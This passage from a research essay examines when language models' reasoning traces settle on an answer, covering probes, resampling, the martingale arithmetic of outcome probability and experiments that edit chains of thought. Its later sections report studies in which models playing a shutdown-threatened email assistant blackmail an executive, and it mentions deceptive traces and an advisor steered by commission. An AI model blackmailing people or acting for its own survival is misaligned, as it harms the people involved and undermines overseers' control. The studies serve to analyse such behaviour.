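Every trace has a largest rise in confidence, so this definition produces a boundary even if confidence climbs evenly from beginning to end. The boundary marks an abrupt change only if the largest rise is much larger than the others. In 3,119 traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote for competition mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest. Confidence also stayed mostly close to its starting or final level, so the change is abrupt for this model and these problems. The ratio of 4.6 doesn't cover the other two models or the other three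 sets of problems in the study.

The researchers also excluded traces for problems that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and traces in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This was reasonable, because reasoning that changes nothing can't show when an answer forms. But it guaranteed that every remaining trace contained a substantial rise in confidence, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample leans towards problems where reasoning matters.

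The position of the boundary depends mainly on the model. Google's gemma-4-26B reached it after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning tokens, depending on the problem set, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. Gemma therefore wrote more than three quarters of its reasoning when it could already give its final answer.

Before the boundary, models often pass through other answers that they would give with some confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, traces with such intermediate answers were more than twice as long as traces without them. Two traces of the same problem tended to pass through the same intermediate answers, with a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. These answers therefore seem to depend more on the problem than on chance.

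A boundary of this sort marks when the model has worked out the answer, which may be long after the outcome was settled, so the boundary need not decide anything. If a model solves a problem 99 percent of the time, but only after working it out, the outcome probability is already 99 percent before the first sentence and can barely rise. The forced answer may still be useless until the calculation is finished and then suddenly become right. Such a trace has a sharp commitment boundary but no fork. The two measures also differ in the binary-digits problem, where the trace turned towards 19 at sentence 13 but the model could not give 19 as a forced answer until much later.

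### Decisions that show before the reasoning starts

In some experiments, the answer seems to be settled before the reasoning starts. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave yes-or-no questions to five small models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At the final colon, before the model had written anything, the researchers read its activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer.

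To build this simple probe, the researchers average the activations for questions that the model goes on to answer "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average, which gives a direction in activation space. A new question scores higher the more closely its activation points in that direction. They judge the probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

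The AUC was above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task. The exception was logical deduction, where it ranged from about 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on this task, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for instance, from 65 to 90 percent. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out these answers while they write, which makes the answers harder to predict beforehand. This fits the differences between tasks but not those between models. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, yet its answers were the easiest to predict, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and its answers were the hardest to predict.

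*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports early signs of a decision in two models trained to reason, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. On two benchmarks, the models had to choose whether to call a tool, such as a function that sets a speaker's volume, or respond without one. Before the first token of reasoning, the best probes predicted this choice with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUC dipped about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning and was close to perfect by the end. The probe's predictions at the start and end matched more than 80 percent of the time.

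Both teams also steered the models along the direction the probe had found and changed some of the decisions, though Cox and colleagues had little success with the one reasoning model they tried. In the other models, at least, the probes had found something that influences the decision.

### Why early signs and late turns are compatible

Before a model samples its first token, its activations depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for every trace from that prompt. A probe at this point can distinguish between prompts, but it can't predict which of two traces from the same prompt will end in deception. Merrill and Srivastava kept one honest and one deceptive trace from each situation. A probe that read the activations before the reasoning would have to give both traces the same score, so its AUC would be exactly 0.5.

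Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. compared different questions, and for many of them the question alone nearly determines the answer. One of the tool benchmarks mixes straightforward requests that an available tool can handle with requests that none of the tools fit. A probe could do well there by detecting whether a suitable tool exists. That would indeed influence the decision, but the probe's success would tell us little about requests that could go either way.

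An invented example shows how both kinds of result can come from the same model. Suppose there are 100 versions of the advisor prompt. In 45 of them the model recommends the structured note 98 percent of the time, in another 45 it does so 2 percent of the time, and in the last 10 it does so half the time. Someone who knew only these rates, and always guessed the likelier ending, would be right in

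(90 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.5) / 100 = 93.2 percent

of cases without reading a word of reasoning. Yet in the 10 balanced prompts the ending depends entirely on what happens in the trace, and one late sentence could decide it. A study that keeps only situations where both endings turn up within a few samples will consist mostly of those 10. In the two-valley picture, the lopsided prompts would start a trace far from the ridge and the balanced ones would start it close by.

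The studies selected problems in ways that make their results differ more. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solves about half the time, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* left out problems that the model could answer correctly at once, where a probe would be most likely to find the answer in advance. The probe studies used whole benchmarks, including many easy items.

Even the tool-calling results are consistent with some decisions being made during reasoning. The early and late readings disagreed in up to a fifth of cases. The reasoning may have changed the decision in some of these, and the early probe may have been wrong in others. The dip near the start could mean that the decision became unsettled again, or that the activations at that point mostly reflect the sentence the model was writing. Resampling from the same prefixes would distinguish these two explanations,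 because the outcome probability would move towards 0.5 only if the decision had become unsettled.

None of this establishes how often a single step decides the outcome of an ordinary trace. Measuring that would require drawing prompts at random, regardless of whether their outcome is open, and resampling throughout each trace. Bigelow and colleagues came closest by drawing their questions largely at random, but their model wrote short answers and is now several generations old.

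For the advisor, the first measurement should therefore be the probability of each outcome given the prompt alone. The traces worth disturbing are those that come from prompts leading to both outcomes about equally often and in which resampling finds a sharp change in outcome probability.

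## Would a trace look committed even if there were no attractor?

Suppose a researcher resamples one of the advisor's traces and finds that the probability of the structured note stays near 50 percent, jumps to 95 percent at sentence 12, and remains high until the advisor recommends the note. A model with no valleys could produce this curve, even though the trace seems to have dropped into a valley at sentence 12 and stayed there. The long level stretch after the jump is the part that looks most like stability, but it follows mostly from arithmetic.

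### Why outcome probability has no drift

Physical chemists call the same quantity the committor. For a molecule that can switch between two forms, it is the probability that the molecule, starting from a given arrangement of its atoms, reaches the new form before the old one. *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (2024) puts the committor at 0 in the old form, 1 in the new form and 0.5 at the transition state between them. According to *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016), the arrangements of a folding protein with a committor of 0.5 form the boundary between two basins.

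A committor doesn't require basins, though. It can be estimated from just two end states and many runs from the same starting point, so even a coin in mid-air has one, with heads and tails as the end states. *Computing committors via Mahalanobis diffusion maps with enhanced sampling data* (2022) also warns that the committor by itself doesn't show how a transition works.

Suppose the note has an outcome probability of 50 percent after ten sentences of a trace, and the model has only three possible next sentences:

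| Next sentence | Chance of writing it | Probability of the note afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dwells on the commission | 30% | 90% |
| Compares expected returns | 50% | 40% |
| Recalls that the client fears losses | 20% | 15% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is 0.27 + 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.50, which is where the trace already stood. It has to be, because every continuation from the ten-sentence prefix begins with one of these three sentences. In general,

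q(prefix) = Σ p(s | prefix) × q(prefix + s),

where q is the outcome probability and the sum runs over all possible next sentences s. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. Zhou, Rong and Lin prove that outcome probability is one for any fixed way of continuing a trace. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, prove the same for masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks all over a text instead of writing from left to right. The result doesn't depend on how the model makes its choice.

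Much apparent persistence follows from this. Suppose the note has reached 95 percent. A trace that later falls to 50 percent or lower has at least a 50 percent chance of ending with a different product. Only 5 percent of all continuations end with a different product, so at most 10 percent can fall that far. In any model, with or without an attractor, at least nine out of ten traces that reach 95 percent therefore stay above 50 percent.

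The recommendation is known at the end of the trace, so the outcome probability there is 0 or 1. At any earlier point, the probability is an average of its possible values at the next step. That average can be 0 or 1 only if all those values are the same, so the probability can't change once it reaches 0 or 1. The curve must therefore end flat, but the flat part can be very short, as it would be if the model tossed a coin in its last sentence.

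A long trace will usually look committed even without an attractor. Zhou, Rong and Lin measure the remaining uncertainty as q(1 − q) and show that it shrinks geometrically if every step resolves at least a fixed fraction of it on average. If the uncertainty starts at 0.25 and falls by 10 percent per sentence, its expected value after 50 sentences is 0.25 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.001. A curve that is flat by then shows that the outcome is settled, but not that anything would restore it after a disturbance.

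### A fixed budget of change

The martingale property also limits how much the curve can move. If a trace starts with outcome probability p, then

expected sum of (change at each sentence)² = p(1 − p).

The final value is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The difference between the final value and p is the sum of the changes at all the sentences. Squaring that sum gives the square of each change plus products of changes at different sentences. The products average zero, because each change averages zero regardless of what came before it, so the squared changes add up to p(1 − p) on average.

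*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this identity to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally. In its example, someone watches two coin tosses and tracks the chance that both come up heads, which starts at 25 percent. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100, so the squared changes sum to 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0 and stays there, so the sum is 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

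For an advisor prompt that leads to the note half the time, the squared changes sum to 0.25 on average. If a trace has 50 sentences and each contributes equally, the expected squared change per sentence is 0.005, so a typical change is about 7 percentage points. A 30-point jump adds 0.09 to the sum, so traces from this prompt can average at most 2.8 such jumps, and they may have none. The junctures that Merrill and Srivastava measured are therefore a finding about their models, but late flatness is not.

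Late flatness is weak evidence of an attractor, because a fair random walk can produce it too. If the probability starts at 50 percent and is equally likely to move up or down by one fourteenth, or about 7 percentage points, at each sentence, it takes 49 sentences on average to reach 0 or 100 percent. Every walk that reaches 100 percent has a last moment when it rises above 80 percent and stays there. A retrospective definition would count that moment as commitment, even though the walk was still equally likely to move up or down next.

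A sharp jump doesn't require an attractor either. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys describe a chain in which the outcome has a fixed chance of being decided at each step and otherwise stays as open as before. If the probability of an outcome starts at 50 percent, every trace is level, jumps 50 points in a single sentence and is level again. When the chance of being decided is 50 percent per sentence, 97 percent of traces are decided within five sentences. When it is 5 percent, about half are still open after 13. The budget is the same in both cases, and nothing in the chain would correct a disturbance. They use the chain to show that the theory doesn't predict whether commitment will be early or sharp, so both have to be measured.

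Measurement error makes curves appear to move more than they do. Suppose the true curve's squared changes add up to 0.25, spread evenly over 50 sentences, and a researcher estimates each point from 50 continuations. Sampling error then adds another 0.25 on average, doubling the sum. Augenblick and Rabin likewise warn that large amounts of noise inflate their measure of movement.

Sorting traces by how they ended creates a different illusion. Suppose the probability of the note is 50 percent and the next sentence will raise or lower it by 10 points with equal chance. Of the traces that eventually recommend the note, 60 percent went up at that sentence and 40 percent went down, so their average rose by 2 points, while the average over all traces stayed the same. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys give the general rule that the average rise among traces that reach an outcome equals the variance of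 the outcome's next probability divided by its current probability, which here is 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02. The average curve for traces that ended with the note will therefore climb steadily, as if the note were an attractor, but the climb comes entirely from selecting traces by outcome.

### Measurements that can drift

Forced answers don't obey the martingale rule, because they predictably improve as a calculation progresses. Zhou, Rong and Lin show how the two measurements are related. At the end of a trace, the forced answer and the final answer are the same, so at any earlier point

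P(final answer correct) − P(forced answer correct) = expected change still to come in P(forced answer correct).

If 90 percent of continuations end correctly but a forced answer would be correct only 20 percent of the time, the forced answer's accuracy has to rise by an average of 70 percentage points before the end. Accuracy can also fall. At 379 points where a small reasoning model already had the correct answer, letting it continue lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

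*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found a larger dip in arithmetic problems. Forced answers were often correct at the prompt, became less accurate during the reasoning and settled only near the end. The paper dates commitment from the point after which every forced answer is correct, so a single late error makes commitment appear later. Suppose forced answers were correct 80 percent of the time at each of ten checkpoints, independently. In 59 percent of traces, the final unbroken run of correct answers would cover three checkpoints or fewer. Random errors could explain some of the late commitment, but not the fall in average accuracy.

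Many studies of commitment, including *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, use measurements of this kind. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) calculates the probability that the model will continue with each answer on a fixed list, and keeps this separate from both the true answer and the model's final answer. These probabilities can drift in the same way.

A model's preferences can also settle early, which the arithmetic of outcome probability doesn't guarantee. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the chance that the preferred action would change by the next measured point fell from 13.3 percent in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9 percent in the last. Some of that fall is expected, since the last preference has to match the action taken. The rest shows only that preferences persist when nothing disturbs them.

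Resampling results can also drift if the way of continuing changes from one prefix to the next. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found that this can produce false breakthroughs. Bulut cut traces at various points and allowed each continuation up to 1,024 more reasoning tokens, so later cuts allowed more reasoning in total. The success rate could jump simply because the remaining work now fit within the limit, even if the reasoning so far had decided nothing.

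To check for this, Bulut also restarted each problem with as many tokens as the prefix and its continuation had together. The study tested two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 mathematics problems, for 178 combinations of model and problem. Only one combination showed a large advantage from the prefix that a restart with a larger token limit didn't also provide. One in 178 overstates the evidence against prefixes, because a breakthrough was a real possibility in only 51 combinations. In the other 127, the model either solved the problem almost immediately or never did. Continuing from the prefix still beat restarting with the same number of tokens in all nine cases with an exact comparison. Mostly the prefixes saved computation, and a long enough restart usually solved the problem too.

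Bulut's labels also show that small samples can mislead. Bulut counted a point as solved if at least three of four continuations succeeded, which happens 31 percent of the time when the true success rate is 50 percent. Bulut therefore ran more continuations in the doubtful cases.

### How text narrows from many possibilities to few

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, explain sudden commitment without any force that holds the outcome in place. They treat everything a model might write as a mixture of sub-populations, such as stories about cats and stories about dogs. In their experiment, they cut off the end of a finished cat story and have the model write a new ending. If they cut only a little, the remaining text still mentions the cat and the new version will be about a cat, but if they remove the first mention of the cat, the new version may be about a dog.

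Their theorem says how much must be cut. It compares groups of texts by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap. The theorem uses these terms:

- S_init is the group the finished text came from, here cat stories.
- S_target is a larger group that contains it, here all pet stories.
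- T_end is the smallest cut that leaves the beginnings of cat stories almost indistinguishable from the beginnings of pet stories in general, with a distance of at most ε.
- T_start is the largest cut that still leaves the beginnings of pet stories clearly different from those of all other stories, with a distance of at least 1 − ε².
- W is the total probability of texts outside S_target divided by the total probability of texts inside it.

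If the cut is at least T_end and at most T_start, then

distance(rewritten cat stories, ordinary pet stories) ≤ ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2).

The model rewrites the cat story as if its only information were that the story is about a pet. When ε = 0.05 and half of what the model writes is pet stories, W is 1 and the distance is at most 0.085.

Suppose the model writes 200-token stories about cats, dogs or ships. The first ten tokens always reveal whether the story is about a pet or a ship, and token 30 names the animal, with no earlier hint of which pet it is. A cut of 170 tokens leaves the word "cat" in place, so the new version is always about a cat. A cut of 171 to 190 tokens removes the word but still leaves the story about a pet, so dogs appear as often as they normally do in pet stories. A larger cut can turn the story into one about a ship. Li and colleagues use the term "critical window"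 for the range of cuts over which the result changes from one group to the other, and for the cat this window is one token wide.

The proof relies on the model generating the continuation from only the text that remains. If cat stories and pet stories begin in almost the same way, their continuations must be almost the same too. If pet stories begin differently from ship stories, their continuations will seldom be about ships. Neither step requires the story to return to cats after someone changes "cat" to "dog".

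The theorem doesn't guarantee that commitment will be abrupt. Li and colleagues note that T_end can be larger than T_start, in which case the theorem is vacuous. The window's width depends on how quickly the text reveals which group it belongs to. One of their examples is a demonstration in which Anthropic's model Claude suddenly switched from coding to looking at pictures of Yellowstone. If the two activities look the same up to some point and clearly differ within a few tokens after it, the window is only those few tokens. In another example, they model mathematical reasoning as a random walk in which a strong solver steps towards the answer with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The window's width is then proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the difference between the solvers makes the window four times as wide.

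One test of the theory had Llama-3.1-8B fill five blanks, such as choosing whether a pirate or a ninja jumped across a ship. The probability of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where the model wrote each choice. If both options were equally likely at each blank, that probability would double each time, from about 3 percent before the first blank to 100 percent after the last. These jumps look like a series of commitments, though each is just the result of the model choosing a word.

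On real mathematics problems, they found that the probability of reproducing the original answer jumped by more than 50 percentage points between consecutive cuts in 42.2 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, 30.2 percent of Phi-3-7B's and 16.6 percent of Qwen-2.5-7B's. They cut the text at fixed fractions of its length, so several smaller changes could add up to one jump.

Answers with a critical window were also less accurate. On one set of easy science questions, Llama's accuracy was 73 points lower when there was a window than when there wasn't. Li and colleagues connect the windows with mistakes in reasoning, and some probably do reflect mistakes. But the starting probabilities would produce a difference in accuracy anyway, as they may have done for Merrill and Srivastava's junctures. On questions that a model usually gets right, the probability of the correct answer starts high, so it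 has much less room to rise than the probability of a wrong one.

The paper also argues that training on examples of corrections can help a model recover from a bad turn. In terms of the theorem, such training puts beginnings that used to appear only in bad texts into good ones too. A critical window marks where the outcome is normally settled, but whether the model can still recover depends on which endings it has learned for that beginning.

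### Two models with the same curve

Suppose two models, R and S, write 40-sentence traces for the advisor. At sentence 12, each picks the structured note or the municipal bond with equal probability and writes the choice down. In model R, that sentence is the only record of the choice, and later sentences copy it. In model S, the choice can also be inferred from other text, such as an earlier description of the client that fits only one of the products. If the record in S contradicts that text, each later sentence has a 30 percent chance of correcting the record.

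If nobody interferes, the two models' curves are identical. The probability of the note is 50 percent up to sentence 11, then goes to 0 or 100 percent at sentence 12 and stays there. That single jump uses the whole budget of 0.25. Forced answers are also the same in both models.

Now a researcher changes the record from the note to the bond just after sentence 12. An answer forced immediately is "bond" in both models. R then copies the new record and always recommends the bond. In S, the chance that the record is still wrong after n more sentences is 0.7ⁿ, so the share of traces that have returned to the note is 1 − 0.7ⁿ:

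| Sentences after the edit | R: back to the note | S: back to the note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 0% | 51% |
| 5 | 0% | 83% |
| 10 | 0% | 97% |

Resampling the undisturbed traces could never have revealed this difference, however many continuations the researcher used, because it covers only states the models reach on their own, and neither model ever contradicts its own record. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys note that after an intervention, the probability of success is the committor of the state the intervention created. Outcome probability can therefore measure recovery, but only after someone has put the trace in a state it wouldn't normally reach.

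Real models sometimes contradict themselves, and S would then show brief reversals that R would not. Those reversals would be hard to interpret, because the model might also have reversed for a good reason. An edit by the researcher avoids this problem, since its timing doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes an account that could fit either R or S. In what it calls hypothesis lock-in, a language model draws an initial guess and then writes reasoning that rarely contradicts it. If the guess exists only in one sentence, changing that sentence changes everything after it, as in R. If the guess has also influenced other parts of the text, or persists in the activations, the model may return to it after the sentence is changed, as in S. In both cases, we should expect the reasoning to agree with the early guess.

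The edit also has to come early enough to distinguish R from S. With only two sentences left after it, S would return to the note about half the time, and with none left, S would look exactly like R.

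## Does a trace return to its course when its text is disturbed?

To find out whether a model copies its latest record or corrects it, researchers have to change the record and let the model continue. They have edited hundreds of thousands of traces, and most still reached the answer they would have reached without the edit. This result is consistent with canalized traces, but nearly all of these traces were solutions to problems with one right answer, which a model can find again without relying on its earlier decisions.

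### Seven edits to a correct solution

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran the largest of these experiments. They used 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all nine of their open-weight reasoning models could solve. They cut each model's own correct trace at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of its length, edited the text there, and had the same model write eight continuations. A trace counted as robust if at least five of the eight reached the right answer.

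| Edit | Median change in trace length across the nine models |
|---|---|
| Add a correct step written by another model | +6% |
| Paraphrase everything up to the cut | −37% |
| Scatter random characters through the last step | +18% |
| Replace the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
| Add a wrong step | +16% |
| Insert a false mathematical fact | +20% |
| Replace the last step with the start of an unrelated trace | +35% |

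Most models recovered from every kind of edit in almost every trace. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest models still ended correctly more than 99 percent of the time after five wrong steps interspersed with some of their own reasoning. Some continuations visibly left the course and came back. For example, after the researchers inserted an opening about bias in machine learning, one model went on to discuss facial recognition, wrote that it had gone off track, and returned to its puzzle about a two-digit number.

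Edits near the beginning of a trace did the most harm, even though they left the model the most room to recover. Before a later edit, the model has already written much of the solution, so one bad step matters less.

von Recum and colleagues attribute much of the recovery to expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". In undisturbed traces, about 15 percent of sentences expressed doubt. After most edits the share rose sharply, then fell back to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The paraphrased text expressed doubt in only 7 percent of its sentences, and the models continued in the same confident tone. Accuracy also fell more consistently than after any other edit, even though the paraphrase kept the meaning.

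The comparison isn't quite even, because the paraphrase replaced all the text up to the cut while the other edits changed a single step. In the logic problems, putting doubt back by adding the word "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised the share of robust traces by only 3 percentage points. Adding it raised the share by 20.5 points after an early switch to an unrelated topic, and by about one point or less after a wrong step or a false fact. The small gain after a paraphrase doesn't settle whether the missing doubt causes the harm, because one word may be too little to restore a cautious style.

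The added length is the closest thing in this experiment to the recovery time of the blood cells. It doesn't seem to measure how strongly an edit pushes a model towards a different answer. The models added far more text after a stray paragraph about the American Civil War than after a wrong step, although only the wrong step supports a different answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much as before even when the added step was correct, so the extra text in that case can't have come from correcting an error.

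### Numbers before and after the boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* shifted randomly chosen numbers in a trace by between 1 and 5 and then forced an answer. Changing 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary left the original answer intact in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when the changes came after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 percent. These results might suggest that a trace becomes harder to disturb once the forced answer has settled.

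These figures come from different amounts of text. To test the part before the boundary, the researchers gave the model only a damaged prefix, with everything after the boundary removed. To test the later part, they kept the whole trace, including an undamaged prefix that was already enough to produce the answer, so it is not surprising that the model did better. A fairer comparison would be to damage the early numbers and keep the later text, which might repeat the correct results.

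The later text also has some influence, because altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28 percent of runs.

Above all, this test can't show a return, because the model has to answer immediately and can't reason its way back. At most it shows that the answer is insensitive to the later numbers, as the shape of a mouse's face is insensitive to changes in *Fgf8* near the gene's normal level.

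### A pull from the question

When a model does resume reasoning and recovers, the cause could lie in the earlier text or in the question. A result from von Recum and colleagues suggests that recovery depends more on the model's ability to answer the question. They edited traces at 30 percent of their length and had models continue traces begun by themselves or by another model. QwQ-32B, one of their strongest models, recovered in 97 to 99 percent of cases, whichever model had written the beginning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered in 65 percent of cases from its own beginnings and in 67 percent from QwQ-32B's. If recovery depended mostly on the earlier text, QwQ-32B's beginnings should have helped the weaker model by more than two percentage points.

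Recovery also becomes less reliable as the questions get harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google that isn't specially trained to reason at length. They cut the solution after the changed step and had the model continue:

| Problems | Accuracy without edits | Wrong answers after an edit |
|---|---|---|
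| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Every solution was correct before it was edited, so the differences don't simply reflect the model's ordinary mistakes. Automatic scoring inflated the last figure by counting some right answers as wrong. In a random sample checked by people, the rate of wrong answers was 24 percent for BIG-Bench Hard, 15 percent for MMLU and zero for GSM8K. Rates also differ between subjects within MMLU, where the format stays the same. Edits led to wrong answers in 7.5 percent of cases for high-school psychology and 53.7 percent for global facts.

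We would expect this if the model recovers by solving the problem again. It doesn't prove that the earlier text contributes nothing, because a half-finished solution to a hard problem might also be easier to disrupt. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave far fewer wrong answers after edits than Gemma did, even though it was less accurate without them. Training a model to reason therefore seems to give it some ability to recover from edits beyond what its accuracy would predict.

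Jia and Mu also varied the size of the error. They replaced a number n with n + 1, 2n or 2n + 3, and the share of wrong answers changed by no more than 4 percentage points. In the two-valley system, the size of a push determines whether the state comes back. For a reasoning trace, numerical size is evidently the wrong scale, since a sum that is off by one can be as misleading as one that is off by fifty. Measuring the width of a basin would require a scale such as how far the edit moves the forced answer.

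A model can recover from an error without correcting it in its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) began traces with an arithmetic error and let the models continue. In one problem, a woman has 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text adds three and four to get six. The model carries this error through its reasoning to reach $20, then recalculates in its final answer and gives the correct $18. Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family did this in 55 to 77 percent of school mathematics problems.

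To test whether the models were simply solving the problem again, Phan and colleagues hid the question before the models gave their final answer. The models still corrected a wrong conclusion in 41 to 67 percent of cases, which Phan and colleagues take as evidence of a hidden ability to notice errors. But in the egg problem, the trace still mentions the 16 eggs, the three eaten, the four baked and the price, so a model could recompute the answer without the question. A stronger test would remove these repeated facts as well, because removing only one of two possible causes could mislead, as with *Krüppel* and *knirps* in the fly.

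Models recover much less often from their own errors than from inserted ones. When these three models reached a wrong conclusion in undisturbed reasoning about school mathematics, their final answers corrected it only 7 to 11 percent of the time. A model makes most of its own errors on problems it finds difficult, while the inserted errors were in easy and hard problems alike. Experiments with inserted errors therefore overestimate how well a model would recover from its own. A failure to recover is also weak evidence that the wrong turn created a valley, since a model that can't solve the problem would stay wrong anyway.

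Nearly all traces recovered from the misleading hint that Zhou and colleagues inserted, which shows the strength of this pull within a single trace. The hint named a wrong answer that the model had given to the same problem in another trace, or else the whole number next to the correct answer. When forced to answer immediately, the model repeated the hinted answer 64.4 percent of the time, but only 5.0 percent of completed traces ended with that answer.

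Zhou and colleagues also found that some problems tend to lead the model to a wrong answer. They had it write eight fresh traces for each of 367 problems. On five problems, at least five of the eight traces reached the correct answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. If the risk of this were the same for every problem, we would expect no such problems. A question can thus lead a model to its usual mistake as well as to the correct answer, so returning to a wrong answer is no better evidence than returning to the correct one that a trace is following its earlier choice.

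### When there is no right answer to find again

A model cannot recompute the answer to a question of taste. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that appeared in over 99 percent of undisturbed answers, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. They then began the trace with a sentence stating a decision to leave that item out, and let the model continue. The item appeared in 7 to 44 percent of these answers, depending on the model and the reason given for leaving it out.

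One inserted sentence was usually enough to change an outcome that otherwise occurred 99 times in 100. The undisturbed answers were uniform because nothing had pushed them, so their uniformity wasn't evidence of canalization. DeepSeek-R1 even left the item out more often when the sentence gave hatred of humans as the reason than when it gave a sensible one. However, the sentence came at the start of the trace, before the model had written any reasoning of its own. The result therefore shows that a strong habit can give way, but it doesn't test whether a commitment made during reasoning would.

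Macar and colleagues disturbed decisions later in the reasoning. In their main setting, the model plays an assistant that handles a company's email. It learns that an executive who is having an affair will shut it down that afternoon. Four models sometimes responded with blackmail and sometimes with a professional appeal or acceptance. The researchers took 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail and inserted sentences that might prevent it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

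The researchers compared two sources for these sentences. Off-policy edits used sentences the model would not plausibly have written at that point, which were handwritten or taken from another model or a different trace. For on-policy edits, the researchers resampled from the prefix until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning. Off-policy edits hardly changed the rate of blackmail, whereas some on-policy edits reduced it to zero.

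Near the insertion, the two kinds of edit had much more similar effects. Handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan in 65 percent of cases, and resampled sentences did so in 67 percent. Many traces therefore seem to have changed course after a handwritten, off-policy edit and later returned, as canalization predicts. But some of these edits changed only the model's method. In one case, the model stopped thinking about the executive's passcode and turned to exploiting the affair. That is hardly a shift towards honesty, so the trace had no change of decision to reverse. Forcing an answer after each insertion would have shown which edits shifted the decision.

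Off-policy edits are not necessarily weak. The sentence about hating humans changed most lists, though the models would surely not have written it. It also named the item to leave out and stated a decision, while many sentences in the blackmail study were vague, such as "But I'm not sure." In mathematics, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had no visible local effect in 9 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for resampled ones. How specific a sentence is, and what task it interrupts, may matter as much as whether the model could have written it.

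Both on-policy and off-policy edits are useful for testing canalization. On-policy edits show whether the outcome survives the ordinary randomness of the model's own writing, while off-policy edits show whether it survives text from outside, such as a document the model reads halfway through a task. The blackmail decisions were robust to the outside text tested, but not to some sentences the model could have sampled itself.

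### Ideas that come back after removal

Deleting a sentence may achieve nothing if the model writes the same thing two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure how persistently an idea comes back, which they call resilience. To find the resilience of a sentence S, they resample from its position and look for the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from the place where the idea reappeared, and continue until it stays away:

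resilience(S) = number of rounds in a row in which the highest value of cos(S, Tⱼ) exceeds τ.

Here Tⱼ are the new sentences in a round, cos is an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and τ is the median similarity in the paper's data. Suppose the advisor writes that the note pays the highest commission. If that idea returns after the first and second removals but not after the third, its resilience is 2.

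They then use the traces from which the idea has disappeared to measure how much it matters:

importance++(S) = D[ p(outcome | nothing like S from that point on) ‖ p(outcome | S) ].

D is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in their earlier measure of counterfactual importance. That measure checks only the sentence written in place of S, so it misses cases where the same idea appears later.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. Their importance, measured as a divergence, was only 0.001 to 0.003. If the chance of blackmail were around 50 percent, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a change of about 3 percentage points. Adding such sentences also made almost no difference. This suggests that writing about wanting to survive did not cause the models to blackmail anyone,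 although Macar and colleagues caution that a motive could influence a model without appearing in its text.

Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and their absence had a larger effect. They are the best candidates so far for something that a trace restores by itself. But the emails about the shutdown and the affair remain in the prompt, and the model can form the same plan from them again. Since all the traces in this test ended in blackmail, the plan could return because of the situation rather than an earlier decision.

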